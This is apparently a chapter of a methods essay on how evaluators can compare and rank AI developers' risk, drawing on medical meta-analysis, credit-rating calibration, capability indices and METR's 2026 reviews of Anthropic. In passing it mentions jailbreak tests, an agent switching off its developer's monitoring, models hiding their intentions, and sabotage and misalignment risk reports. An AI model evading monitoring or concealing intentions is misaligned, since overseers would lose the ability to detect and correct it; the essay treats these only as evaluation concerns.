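Sometimes nobody has tested A's and B's models under the same conditions. If one evaluator has tested A's model and another has tested B's, the two may still be comparable through a third model that both evaluators tested.

Medical researchers use this approach when no trial has compared two drugs directly but each has been tested against the same alternative. It is often called Bucher's method, after an author of *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997). For AI models, the third model, R, could be an open-weight model, since both evaluators can download the same version. Let d_AR be A's score minus R's score in the first evaluator's test, and d_BR be B's score minus R's in the second evaluator's. Then

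d_AB = d_AR − d_BR

Var(d_AB) = Var(d_AR) + Var(d_BR)

Suppose that A's −2.0 and B's −2.6 came from different evaluators. The first evaluator scored R at −2.5, so A was 0.5 above R. The second scored R at −3.3, so B was 0.7 above R. The indirect comparison puts A 0.2 below B, although A's raw score was 0.6 higher. The second evaluator's conditions apparently lowered R's score by 0.8, and they probably lowered B's score too.

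The method loses some precision because it uses four measurements instead of two. If each has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of the indirect comparison is 0.4. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about −1.0 to 0.6, which is a better answer than the raw scores gave, even though the evaluator can't say which model succeeds more often.

Comparing two treatments indirectly, through a third, depends on an assumption called *transitivity*, which is that the trials are similar in everything that could change the effects. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with trials of dietary advice. Some trials compare doctors with dietitians, and others compare nurses with dietitians. A reviewer can use the dietitians to compare doctors with nurses, but not if patients saw the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly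 in the other.

For AI models, the assumption is that switching from one evaluator's conditions to the other's would change the scores of A, B and R by the same amount in log-odds. This would be false if the second evaluator's software worked well with B's model but badly with R, or if that evaluator had turned off the filters on only one of the two. Comparing A and B directly from their raw scores would be worse. Chaimani and colleagues reject the medical equivalent, in which reviewers ignore the shared alternative and compare the patients who took one drug with those who took the other.

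Indirect comparisons can mislead even when the trials are good. The 1997 paper applied the method to two treatments for preventing a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment, while trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64. Chance may explain the disagreement (p = 0.11), but a reader with only the indirect result would have expected a much larger benefit than the direct trials found.

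*Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* notes that without a direct comparison, nobody can check whether direct and indirect results agree. AI evaluators can work around this more easily than doctors can, because both evaluators can test a second reference model. If one reference model scores 0.8 lower under the second evaluator's conditions and the other scores only 0.1 lower, the conditions clearly affect models differently, and the evaluator shouldn't guess how they affected B's model.

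### Why quality scores mislead

One shortcut is to score each piece of evidence for quality, say from 0 to 10, and give better evidence more weight. Villner and Bottai describe a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5, and reports on a series of cases 0.2. Such weights make some sense if the only problem with weaker studies is that their results are more erratic.

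Quality weights don't work when the errors are all in one direction. Suppose the evaluator has a good test of B's model that gives −2.1 and a weak one that gives −2.6. If the weak test gets half the weight of the good one, the average is −2.27, which still includes a third of the weak test's bias. If the weak test is the only one, the average is −2.6 whatever its weight. Having only a weak test is usual when developers grant unequal access, so quality weights fail where an evaluator most needs a correction. Turner and colleagues add that many of the items in quality scores may have nothing to do with bias.

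The choice of scoring system can also determine the result. In 1999, researchers used 25 different quality scales to grade the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of the blood-thinning drug heparin with the standard one. On six scales, the trials rated high-quality showed no significant advantage for the newer drug, while those rated low-quality did. On seven others, the reverse was true. On the remaining twelve, quality made little difference.

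The researchers then looked at three aspects of quality separately and found that only one had a detectable effect. When the people assessing patients knew which drug each patient had received, the trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by about 35% on average. An overall score hid this effect by combining it with the other two aspects. An evaluator should similarly estimate the separate effects of filters, model version and elicitation, instead of rating a test "7 out of 10".

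### Rating certainty separately

Medical reviewers widely use GRADE, which separates the size of an effect from the certainty of the evidence for it and rates that certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* explains that the evidence for a large effect can be of low certainty. GRADE's summary tables give the effect, the certainty and the reasons for rating the certainty up or down, according to HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE* (2025).

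*Core GRADE 4* (2025) sets out a fixed procedure for rating certainty. Randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers may rate evidence down if the studies have a high risk of bias. They may rate up well-conducted studies without randomisation if the effect is large, since a modest bias is unlikely to explain all of it. CAISI's jailbreak test is a good candidate for rating up because DeepSeek's models complied much more often than the American ones, but the unadjusted difference between A's 12% and B's 7% is not a good candidate.

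Reviewers also have to decide which claim to rate. *Core GRADE 2* lets them ask either whether a treatment has any effect or whether its effect is big enough to matter. The choice matters for A and B because, after the bias adjustment, there is about a 99% chance that B's model succeeds at fewer than a third of the harmful tasks, but only a 56% chance that it succeeds less often than A's. The same evidence can therefore support a fairly confident claim about B's model alone, but almost no claim about how it ranks against A's.

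The evaluator could report its findings like this.

| Claim | Estimate | Certainty | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate of A's model | 12% (7–19%) | Moderate | Good elicitation, but only one test |
| Success rate of B's model | 11% (3–30%) | Low | Weak elicitation of unknown effect |
| Success rate of C's model without filters | None | Not rated | Filters on, and only a few dozen attempts |
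| B's model succeeds less often than A's | 56% chance | Very low | The order depends on the assumed bias |

Certainty ratings are still judgements, and Clarity Research describes them as reflecting the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. Another evaluator might reasonably rate the evidence on A as low, and a reader who knows the main reason for each rating can see where the two disagree. The evaluator also shouldn't widen B's interval again because of B's low rating, since the interval already includes the uncertainty about elicitation that the rating describes.

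### Structured arguments

Much of the evidence about a developer is qualitative. An internal email may show that managers ignored a warning, or an interview may reveal that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at weekends. Turning such facts into scores would usually add false precision.

A *structured argument* is a better way to combine unequal evidence. The evaluator starts with a claim about the developer, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and lists the evidence for and against each one. Suppose the main claim is that developer B would stop an AI agent that was misusing B's computers. This claim holds only if B monitors all its agents, the monitoring detects misuse, and staff act on the alert in time.

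The evaluator can give rough probabilities to these smaller claims if it has grounds for them. If they are 90%, 80% and 90%, and the claims are independent, the main claim has a probability of about 65%, so B may have a one in three chance of failing even though each part sounds fairly safe. Without independence, the main claim's probability could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

Using the same claims for every developer lets readers compare them one claim at a time. A might have strong evidence that its staff act on alerts but a known gap in its monitoring, while B has good coverage on paper and no evidence about its staff. For C, the evaluator would have no evidence on any of the claims. Comparing claim by claim is more useful than giving an overall grade, because it shows readers what would have to change for the judgement to change.

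A shared set of claims can also leave something out. If nobody thought to ask whether an agent could switch off the monitoring, all three developers' arguments will have the same gap. The evaluator should ask someone who didn't write the argument to look for ways the main claim could be false even if every smaller claim were true.

### Panels of experts

Someone still has to decide how strong each argument is, and evaluators often ask several experts. The procedure Turner and colleagues used is a good model. One assessor filled in a checklist of possible biases for each study. All four assessors then read the original papers and met to settle questions of fact. Each then estimated the biases alone, so that no one could sway the others. The team told assessors when their answers were extremely far from the others', but let them change an answer only if they had made a mistake.

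For each study, the checklist took at least three hours and each assessor spent about another two. Turner and colleagues think four or five assessors are enough, provided they are knowledgeable and willing to do the work.

In their example, the four assessors' adjustments produced odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31. The highest figure was mainly due to a disagreement about one study, and the assessors' results were very similar without it. Experts on AI risk will probably disagree much more. The four assessors were the paper's authors and were judging familiar kinds of medical study, whereas Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI.

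Turner and colleagues combined the answers by taking the median of the assessors' estimates and the median of their standard errors, to represent a typical assessor's opinion. When opinions are seriously divided, they recommend showing each assessor's result separately. If two panellists think developer B has a 5% chance of a serious security failure and two think it has a 65% chance, the 35% average describes a view that nobody holds and hides the panel's most important finding, which is that its members disagree.

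Panellists may also disagree about how high the risks are but agree on how they rank. Suppose five panellists estimate the chance of a serious security failure at each of developers A and B over the next year.

| Panellist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 37% |

Every panellist thinks B is riskier than A, but anyone who saw only the ranges of their estimates, 10% to 50% for A and 15% to 60% for B, would conclude that the panel couldn't tell which was riskier. The ranges overlap because pessimists gave both developers high figures and optimists gave both low ones, so the evaluator should compare each panellist's two answers before averaging. Readers of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can't make this comparison because the institute keeps its reviewers' individual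 grades confidential.

### Counting one claim several times

The panel's agreement about A and B would be weaker evidence if all five panellists had relied on the same document, and sources that seem independent often do have a single origin.

Turner and colleagues found this problem in the pregnancy studies. Three of the 11 used the same comparison group of untreated women. The two later studies added more women who had received the injection but no new untreated women, so any peculiarity in the comparison group would have affected all three results. Turner and colleagues kept only the earliest of the three.

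Claims about AI developers can spread in the same way. Suppose B writes in its safety report that its monitoring covers all its internal agents. B repeats the claim in a survey, a rating organisation gives B credit for the answer, a newspaper reports the rating, and an auditor with limited access quotes the safety report. The evaluator now has five documents, but the only evidence is B's word. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors rely more heavily on information from the company at lower assurance levels, so the auditor's report may be less independent than it looks.

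The error can be large. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks B's claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that B would be twice as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. Hearing the claim once should raise that probability to 67%. If the evaluator treats the five documents as independent, it will double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and conclude that the claim is 97% likely to be true.

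Sources often overlap only in part. If n estimates each have a standard error s, and every pair has a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

If five estimates each have variance s² and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 0.84s², compared with 0.2s² if they were independent. The five are worth only about 1.2 independent estimates. The same is true of panellists, so adding more experts who have all read the same report does little to improve the panel's estimate.

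To avoid double counting, the evaluator can record where each piece of evidence came from and group the items that share an origin. For B's monitoring, the record would have one entry for B's own statement, however many documents repeat it. If the evaluator then examined the monitoring logs and found agents missing from them, that finding would be a second entry and should count for far more than the five documents.

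## Putting developers on one scale and deciding whether to rank them

An evaluator who has judged each developer will usually want to put them all on one scale, such as low to high or A to F. Readers then assume that a grade means the same thing for every developer. They make the same assumption about borrowers' credit ratings, but regulators can check those ratings against actual defaults.

### How a credit grade gets its meaning

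A scale is well *calibrated* if each grade corresponds to the same frequency of bad outcomes wherever an agency gives it. Bank regulators care about this because the capital a bank must hold against a loan can depend on the borrower's grade. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Credit risk* (2026) gives national supervisors guidance on checking an agency's grades against its three-year default rates, the shares of borrowers in each grade who default within three years.

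| Grade | Long-run reference rate | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA to AA | 0.10% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| A | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| BBB | 1.00% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 7.50% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 20.00% | 28.6% | 35.0% |

The reference rates are 20-year averages from the major agencies. A supervisor compares an agency's ten-year average with the reference rate, and its two most recent three-year rates with the monitoring and trigger levels. The Committee used simulations to set the monitoring level at the 99th percentile and the trigger level at the 99.9th, so an agency with sound grades should exceed the monitoring level only about 1% of the time. These figures are guidance, and a supervisor can decide that a high default rate has a temporary cause.

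The steps between grades are very unequal. Moving from the top grade to A multiplies the default rate by 2.5, while moving from BBB to BB multiplies it by 7.5. Averaging letter grades can therefore mislead. BBB is halfway between the top grade and B in the table, but a portfolio split equally between the top grade and B would have a default rate of about 10%, ten times the rate for BBB.

Even with decades of data, the same letter rating can mean different things for different kinds of borrower. Moody's and its competitor S&P had both told American authorities that their scales were consistent. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund tested this for Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 in *Credit ratings across asset classes* (Review of Finance, 2017).

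| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local government (a sample) | 0% | 0.44 |
| National government | 0% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

Structured finance means bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages. The accuracy ratio measures how well the grades order bonds by risk, and would be zero if Moody's had assigned the grades at random. A scale can order bonds well and still be badly calibrated, for example if every grade has twice the default rate that investors expect. Moody's grades for structured finance ordered bonds poorly and were also badly calibrated.

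The financial crisis doesn't explain all of the differences, because they remained after the researchers accounted for when each bond was issued. The researchers mainly blame the agencies' incentives, since the agencies gave the most generous grades to the bonds that earned them the most. In 2005, agencies earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance as from rating corporate bonds.

An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake by using one scale for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, or for developers that release their model weights and those that don't. The evaluator would have no default table to reveal the error.

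### Calibrating without catastrophes

Suppose an evaluator wants "low risk" to mean at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe over three years. To be 95% confident of this from a clean record alone, the evaluator would need about 300 three-year periods without a catastrophe, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Nine developers would take a century to accumulate that record, even if their risks were independent and never changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, but that this may be impossible when the harm is irreversible or global.

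Less serious incidents are a partial substitute. Suppose "low" means at most a 5% chance that one of a developer's agents will break into an outside system in the next six months. An evaluator that gives 20 low grades should expect about one incident. If incidents are independent, the chance of four or more is only 1.6%, so an evaluator that sees that many should suspect that its low grade is too generous. To match the Basel monitoring level, it could set its alarm threshold at five incidents.

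This shows only whether the grades predict break-ins. A developer that is good at preventing break-ins may be unprepared for a model that hides its intentions. The record of incidents also depends on how well each developer detects and reports them. The Future of Life Institute warns that it probably understates the extent of harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

Near misses are events that would have caused serious harm if one more safeguard had failed. They are more common than accidents, but converting them into a level of risk requires knowing how often the last safeguard fails. A developer with ten near misses a year should expect an accident every five years if the last safeguard fails one time in 50, but every century if it fails one time in 1,000. Developers may also count near misses differently, so the counts are more useful for following one developer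 over time than for comparing several.

Forecasts address catastrophes directly, and evaluators can check forecasters' short-term predictions. But even specialists' predictions about AI can be badly wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured for software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March, METR had put one model at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too conservative.

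Forecasts may be more reliable for comparing developers than for estimating how dangerous each one is, because a forecaster's general optimism or pessimism affects the estimates for all of them. This advantage depends on the forecaster knowing roughly the same amount about every developer.

Evaluators should use forecasts for catastrophes, since there is little else to use, and test their grades against precisely defined incidents. Under the Basel rules, supervisors may ask a rating agency with less than ten years of data what default rate it expects for each grade, and hold it to the answer. Before its first report, an AI evaluator could similarly publish the incident rate it expects for each grade, so that readers would know what the grades mean and could later check them.

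### Linking different tests of ability

Ability is easier to put on a common scale than risk, because there are far more test results for models than disasters involving developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework that estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together. Like CAISI's method, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

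A model that has taken both tests links them, as the shared reference model did for A and B. With many models and tests, the estimate no longer depends on a single link, but each link still relies on the tests measuring roughly the same ability.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The index showed that the three developers were close, but it couldn't rank OpenAI and Anthropic against each other.

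A linked scale also has the faults of the tests it is built from. According to the same newsletter, Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

Differences on such scales are hard to interpret. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the statistical model, so a ten-point lead shows which AI model is ahead but not how much more it can do.

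METR's time horizons have more natural units but a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator that reports A's time horizon as ten times B's should also give the two time horizons.

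### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the kth token a probability p_k before seeing it, then the model's log-perplexity, or *loss*, is

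L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_k.

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

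Perplexity is useful for comparison because evaluators can measure it without having to elicit a model's full ability, and because it can still improve when models are close to the maximum score on a benchmark. OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

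Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December by publishing the company's own loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of loss as a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after the first stage but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

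The units are a more basic problem for anyone comparing developers. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) noted that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose developer A's and developer B's models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If A's model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and B's into 1,400, A's loss per token is 0.70 and B's is 0.50. A limit at 0.60 would stop B but not A.

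Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies also measured loss on different texts. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

An evaluator could get comparable perplexity figures by giving every developer's model the same secret text. The evaluator would need the probabilities from each model before reinforcement learning, and C doesn't share the probabilities even from its public product. The results would still measure only part of each model's ability and nothing about its safeguards. Perplexity is much better suited to tracking the pace of progress than to ranking developers by risk.

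### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

Ratings of safety practices avoid these technical problems, but a ranking can depend on how the evaluator averages and rounds. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. The Future of Life Institute publishes each company's results in the six domains only as letter grades. Converting those grades back into numbers with the standard American values puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

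| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | F (0) | F (0) |
| Current harms | C− (1.7) | C− (1.7) |
| Safety frameworks | D− (0.7) | D− (0.7) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | F (0) | D− (0.7) |
| Information sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Average of the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Published score | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The institute didn't necessarily make a mistake. It averages the reviewers' numbers before turning them into letters, and it seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although a B− (2.7) was much closer. If the institute rounded the domain scores the same way, an F could be anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's letters would then fit any overall score from 0.57 to 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's any score from 0.68 to 1.12.

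The two companies' letter grades differ only in governance, where their scores could be as close as 0.69 and 0.70. Z.ai may have scored slightly higher in the other domains without getting a higher grade in any of them.

Neither order is reliable. Even if all seven reviewers had graded a domain, one of them giving Alibaba Cloud a D− instead of an F there would have raised its overall score by at least 0.017, which is more than the published gap. The reviewers may have disagreed by much more than that about either company, but their grades are confidential.

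The order of the top four companies is much more robust. The information-sharing domain is an obvious one to question because it directly rewards openness. Without it, and allowing for rounding, Anthropic would score between 2.45 and 2.53, OpenAI 2.14 to 2.20, Google DeepMind 1.81 to 1.87, and Meta 1.24 to 1.32. These ranges don't overlap, and removing any other single domain also leaves the top four in order. But disclosure still affects the scores in the other five domains.

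### Why ratings disagree

When two ratings rank companies differently, it helps to know why. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon studied this for ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. They sorted six rating agencies' indicators into a shared list of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts: *scope* (which categories an agency includes), *measurement* (how it assesses each category) and *weight* (how much each category counts).

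Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, so the agencies would have resolved little by agreeing on weights. The researchers also found that an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence its scores in particular categories. Reviewers of AI developers could make the same error if they already think of one company as the responsible one.

The same approach helps explain why the Index put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put it a point behind. Google DeepMind's lead in the Index adds up to 4.14 grade points across the six domains. In safety frameworks, the only domain that Stelling and colleagues scored, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta got a C−, a difference of less than 0.6 points. At least 85% of the lead therefore comes from domains their study didn't cover.

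The two assessments differ somewhat even on frameworks. This may be due to measurement, but it may also reflect real changes, because both companies updated their frameworks between the assessments.

The choice of weights has little effect on which developer ranks first in the Index. OpenAI beats Anthropic only in risk assessment, where both got a C+, so its lead there is less than 0.4 points. If the other five domains counted equally, risk assessment would need more than 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to come first, up from a sixth now. An evaluator could publish a calculation like this with any ranking, so that readers who prefer other weights can see whether those weights would change the result.

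### Rank intervals and league tables

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe the statistical problems with ranking schools and hospitals in *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996). A school's exam results depend on the pupils it admits, and a hospital's death rate depends on how ill its patients are. Adjusting for these differences helps but is never perfect. Even after adjustment, the margins of error are often too wide to separate most institutions, although each one's position in the table looks exact.

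A *rank interval* shows this uncertainty as the range of positions a developer could plausibly hold. To calculate one, the evaluator draws a random score for each developer from the range the evidence supports, ranks the developers by score, and repeats this thousands of times. A developer's 95% rank interval is a range of positions that includes its rank in at least 95% of the draws.

After allowing for bias, the evaluator estimated the success rate of A's model on harmful tasks at −2.0 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.28, and that of B's model at −2.1, with a standard error of 0.63. Suppose C now agrees to the same test and its model scores −0.5, with a standard error of 0.4. C's model has the highest success rate in about 98% of the draws, so its rank interval includes only third place. The intervals for A and B both run from first to second. A league table would put B first, A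 second and C third, although B's model has a lower success rate than A's in only 56% of the draws.

If developer C refuses the test, it could rank above, between or below A and B. A developer that withholds evidence therefore makes the other developers' ranks less certain as well as its own.

More developers also mean more chances to get the order wrong. Nine developers form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally risky and the evaluator tested every pair at the usual 5% error rate, it would still find a difference in about two pairs on average.

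### When to rank

An evaluator could use the following rule, provided it has judged every developer on the same question over the same window.

1. *Put two developers in order* if there is at least a 95% chance that one poses more risk than the other, and this remains true under every reasonable assumption about bias and missing evidence. The difference should also be large enough to affect somebody's decision.
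2. *Publish a full ranking* only if every pair passes this test, using a stricter standard when there are many pairs.
3. *Use broad bands* if the evidence can't settle the order but can show roughly how high each developer's risk is. Choose the boundaries before seeing the scores, and place a developer in a band only if there is at least a 90% chance that it belongs there.
4. *Leave two developers unordered* if a reasonable change in the assumptions would reverse them, or if either has no score.

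The 95% and 90% figures are conventions, and a decision that is easy to reverse can justify a lower standard. An inspector who has to visit one developer first can act on a 56% chance. A public ranking should meet a higher standard because it can affect a developer's reputation for years.

Under this rule, A and B stay unranked, because the chance that B's model succeeds less often than A's ranged from 28% to 93%, depending on the assumed bias in B's score. Both could still go in a band for models that succeed at fewer than a third of the harmful tasks, since each has at least a 99% chance of belonging there. A boundary at 10% would be too fine to place either model with confidence, because A's has about a 24% chance of being below it and B's about 44%.

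Bands still exaggerate small differences near their boundaries. A developer just above a boundary looks clearly worse than one just below it, as with Z.ai's F and Alibaba Cloud's D− in governance. Giving a borderline developer a range of two bands, such as "low to moderate", avoids this.

The evaluator also should not describe A and B as equal. The 95% interval for the gap between them runs from about −1.25 to 1.45 in log-odds, so the odds that A's model succeeds could be more than four times B's, or B's could be about 3.5 times A's. To call them equal, the evaluator would need to rule out any difference that matters, which usually takes more testing than showing that one is worse.

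## Publishing the comparison and checking it later

An evaluator that does not rank A and B against each other has to publish enough for readers to understand why and for others to check later whether that decision was right. A standard entry for each developer, with the same fields in the same order, can hold most of this information.

### What each entry should contain

Each entry should give the judgement, the evaluator's confidence in it, and the assessment window. It should also list the models tested, the evaluator's access to them, the effort spent on elicitation, and any missing information or redactions. The last field should name something that could realistically happen and would change the conclusion. "New evidence could alter this judgement" is not useful here because it is true of every judgement.

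These sample entries cover one question, which is how often each developer's model succeeds at harmful test tasks.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | Fewer than a third of tasks; best estimate 12% (7–19%) | Fewer than a third of tasks; best estimate 11% (3–30%) | No level given |
| Confidence | High for the band, moderate for the estimate | High for the band, low for the estimate | Not applicable |
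| Window | 1 September to 31 October | 1 September to 31 October | 1 September to 31 October |
| Model tested | Newest internal model | Released model only | Public product |
| Access | Grey-box, 30 business days, internal documents, interviews | Black-box, 20 business days, part of a safety report | An ordinary customer's, 20 business days |
| Elicitation | A's engineers helped | Weak; the estimate includes a correction for this | A few dozen attempts, filters on |
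| Missing information | Nothing the evaluator asked for | Internal research model, withheld pages | Everything except the public product |
| Redactions | Two passages on monitoring, neither relevant to this judgement | None | None |
| What would change the conclusion | A newer model, or a retest above one third | A retest with as much effort as A's, or any test of the internal model | Any test without filters |

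The order of A and B belongs in its own entry, because it is a claim about the pair. That entry would read: "We do not rank A and B. We estimate a 56% chance that B's model succeeds less often than A's, and reasonable changes to our correction for elicitation would make the opposite order more likely."

C's entry also needs a sentence or two of explanation, or readers will supply their own. The evaluator might write: "C's public product succeeded at 5% of the tasks with its filters on. We could not tell whether it was unable to do the others or refused to, and C declined to give us more access. This is neither a good nor a bad result for C."

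### Four sets of terms between METR and Anthropic

The access and redaction fields need a new entry for every report, because the terms can change even when the evaluator and developer stay the same. METR published at least four assessments involving Anthropic between May and November 2026, each on different terms.

| Published | Subject | METR's evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
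| May | Four-company pilot | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw; no right to approve the report |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days of testing | Could review and edit the text |
| October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | That report alone | Could veto publication or redact any part |
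| November | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information |

The September document was a summary for Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved it. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced deeper access for evaluators.

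Anthropic didn't use its October veto, but readers can know that only because the review was published. If a developer vetoes one of three reviews, the public sees the other two and can't tell that one was withheld. An evaluator that agrees to a veto should therefore announce the review before starting it.

The November assessment was much more thorough. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the published report.

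The amount of redaction in a review partly reflects how much secret evidence the evaluator has seen, so readers should look at it together with the access field. The October review's lack of redactions is not a reason to trust it more, because its reviewers had seen only one document and Anthropic had little to remove.

### How METR reported the redactions

METR's agreement allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR did so at the top of the November report, and included Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was that the information could speed up other developers. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

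METR's other disclosures were less complete or concerned less important material. When a reader asked about METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed three kinds of redacted material, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none had affected the conclusions. In the four-company pilot, METR flagged redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note. A short redaction statement may mean that little was removed, or that the evaluator mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

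Evaluators can also check a developer's redactions of its own report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public evidence but had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An evaluator should state whether it reviewed the developer's omissions, because readers may assume that an outside reviewer has approved all of them.

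The evidence that remains after the November redactions supports some of METR's conclusions better than others. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before comes with a public measurement, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that this measurement showed an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

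Readers can argue about those numbers, but they have much less evidence for judging METR's view that AI itself causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and hadn't seen the full report, so she had no more access to those reasons than other readers. Evaluators could make such gaps easier to see by marking whether each conclusion rests mainly on public or redacted evidence.

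Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all, and he suggests that Congress ask to see the full version. That seems a good compromise for evidence that would help competitors, because at least one reader who doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill could check the evaluator's work.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

The main disagreement in November was over a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR thought the July 2026 models might already have crossed it.

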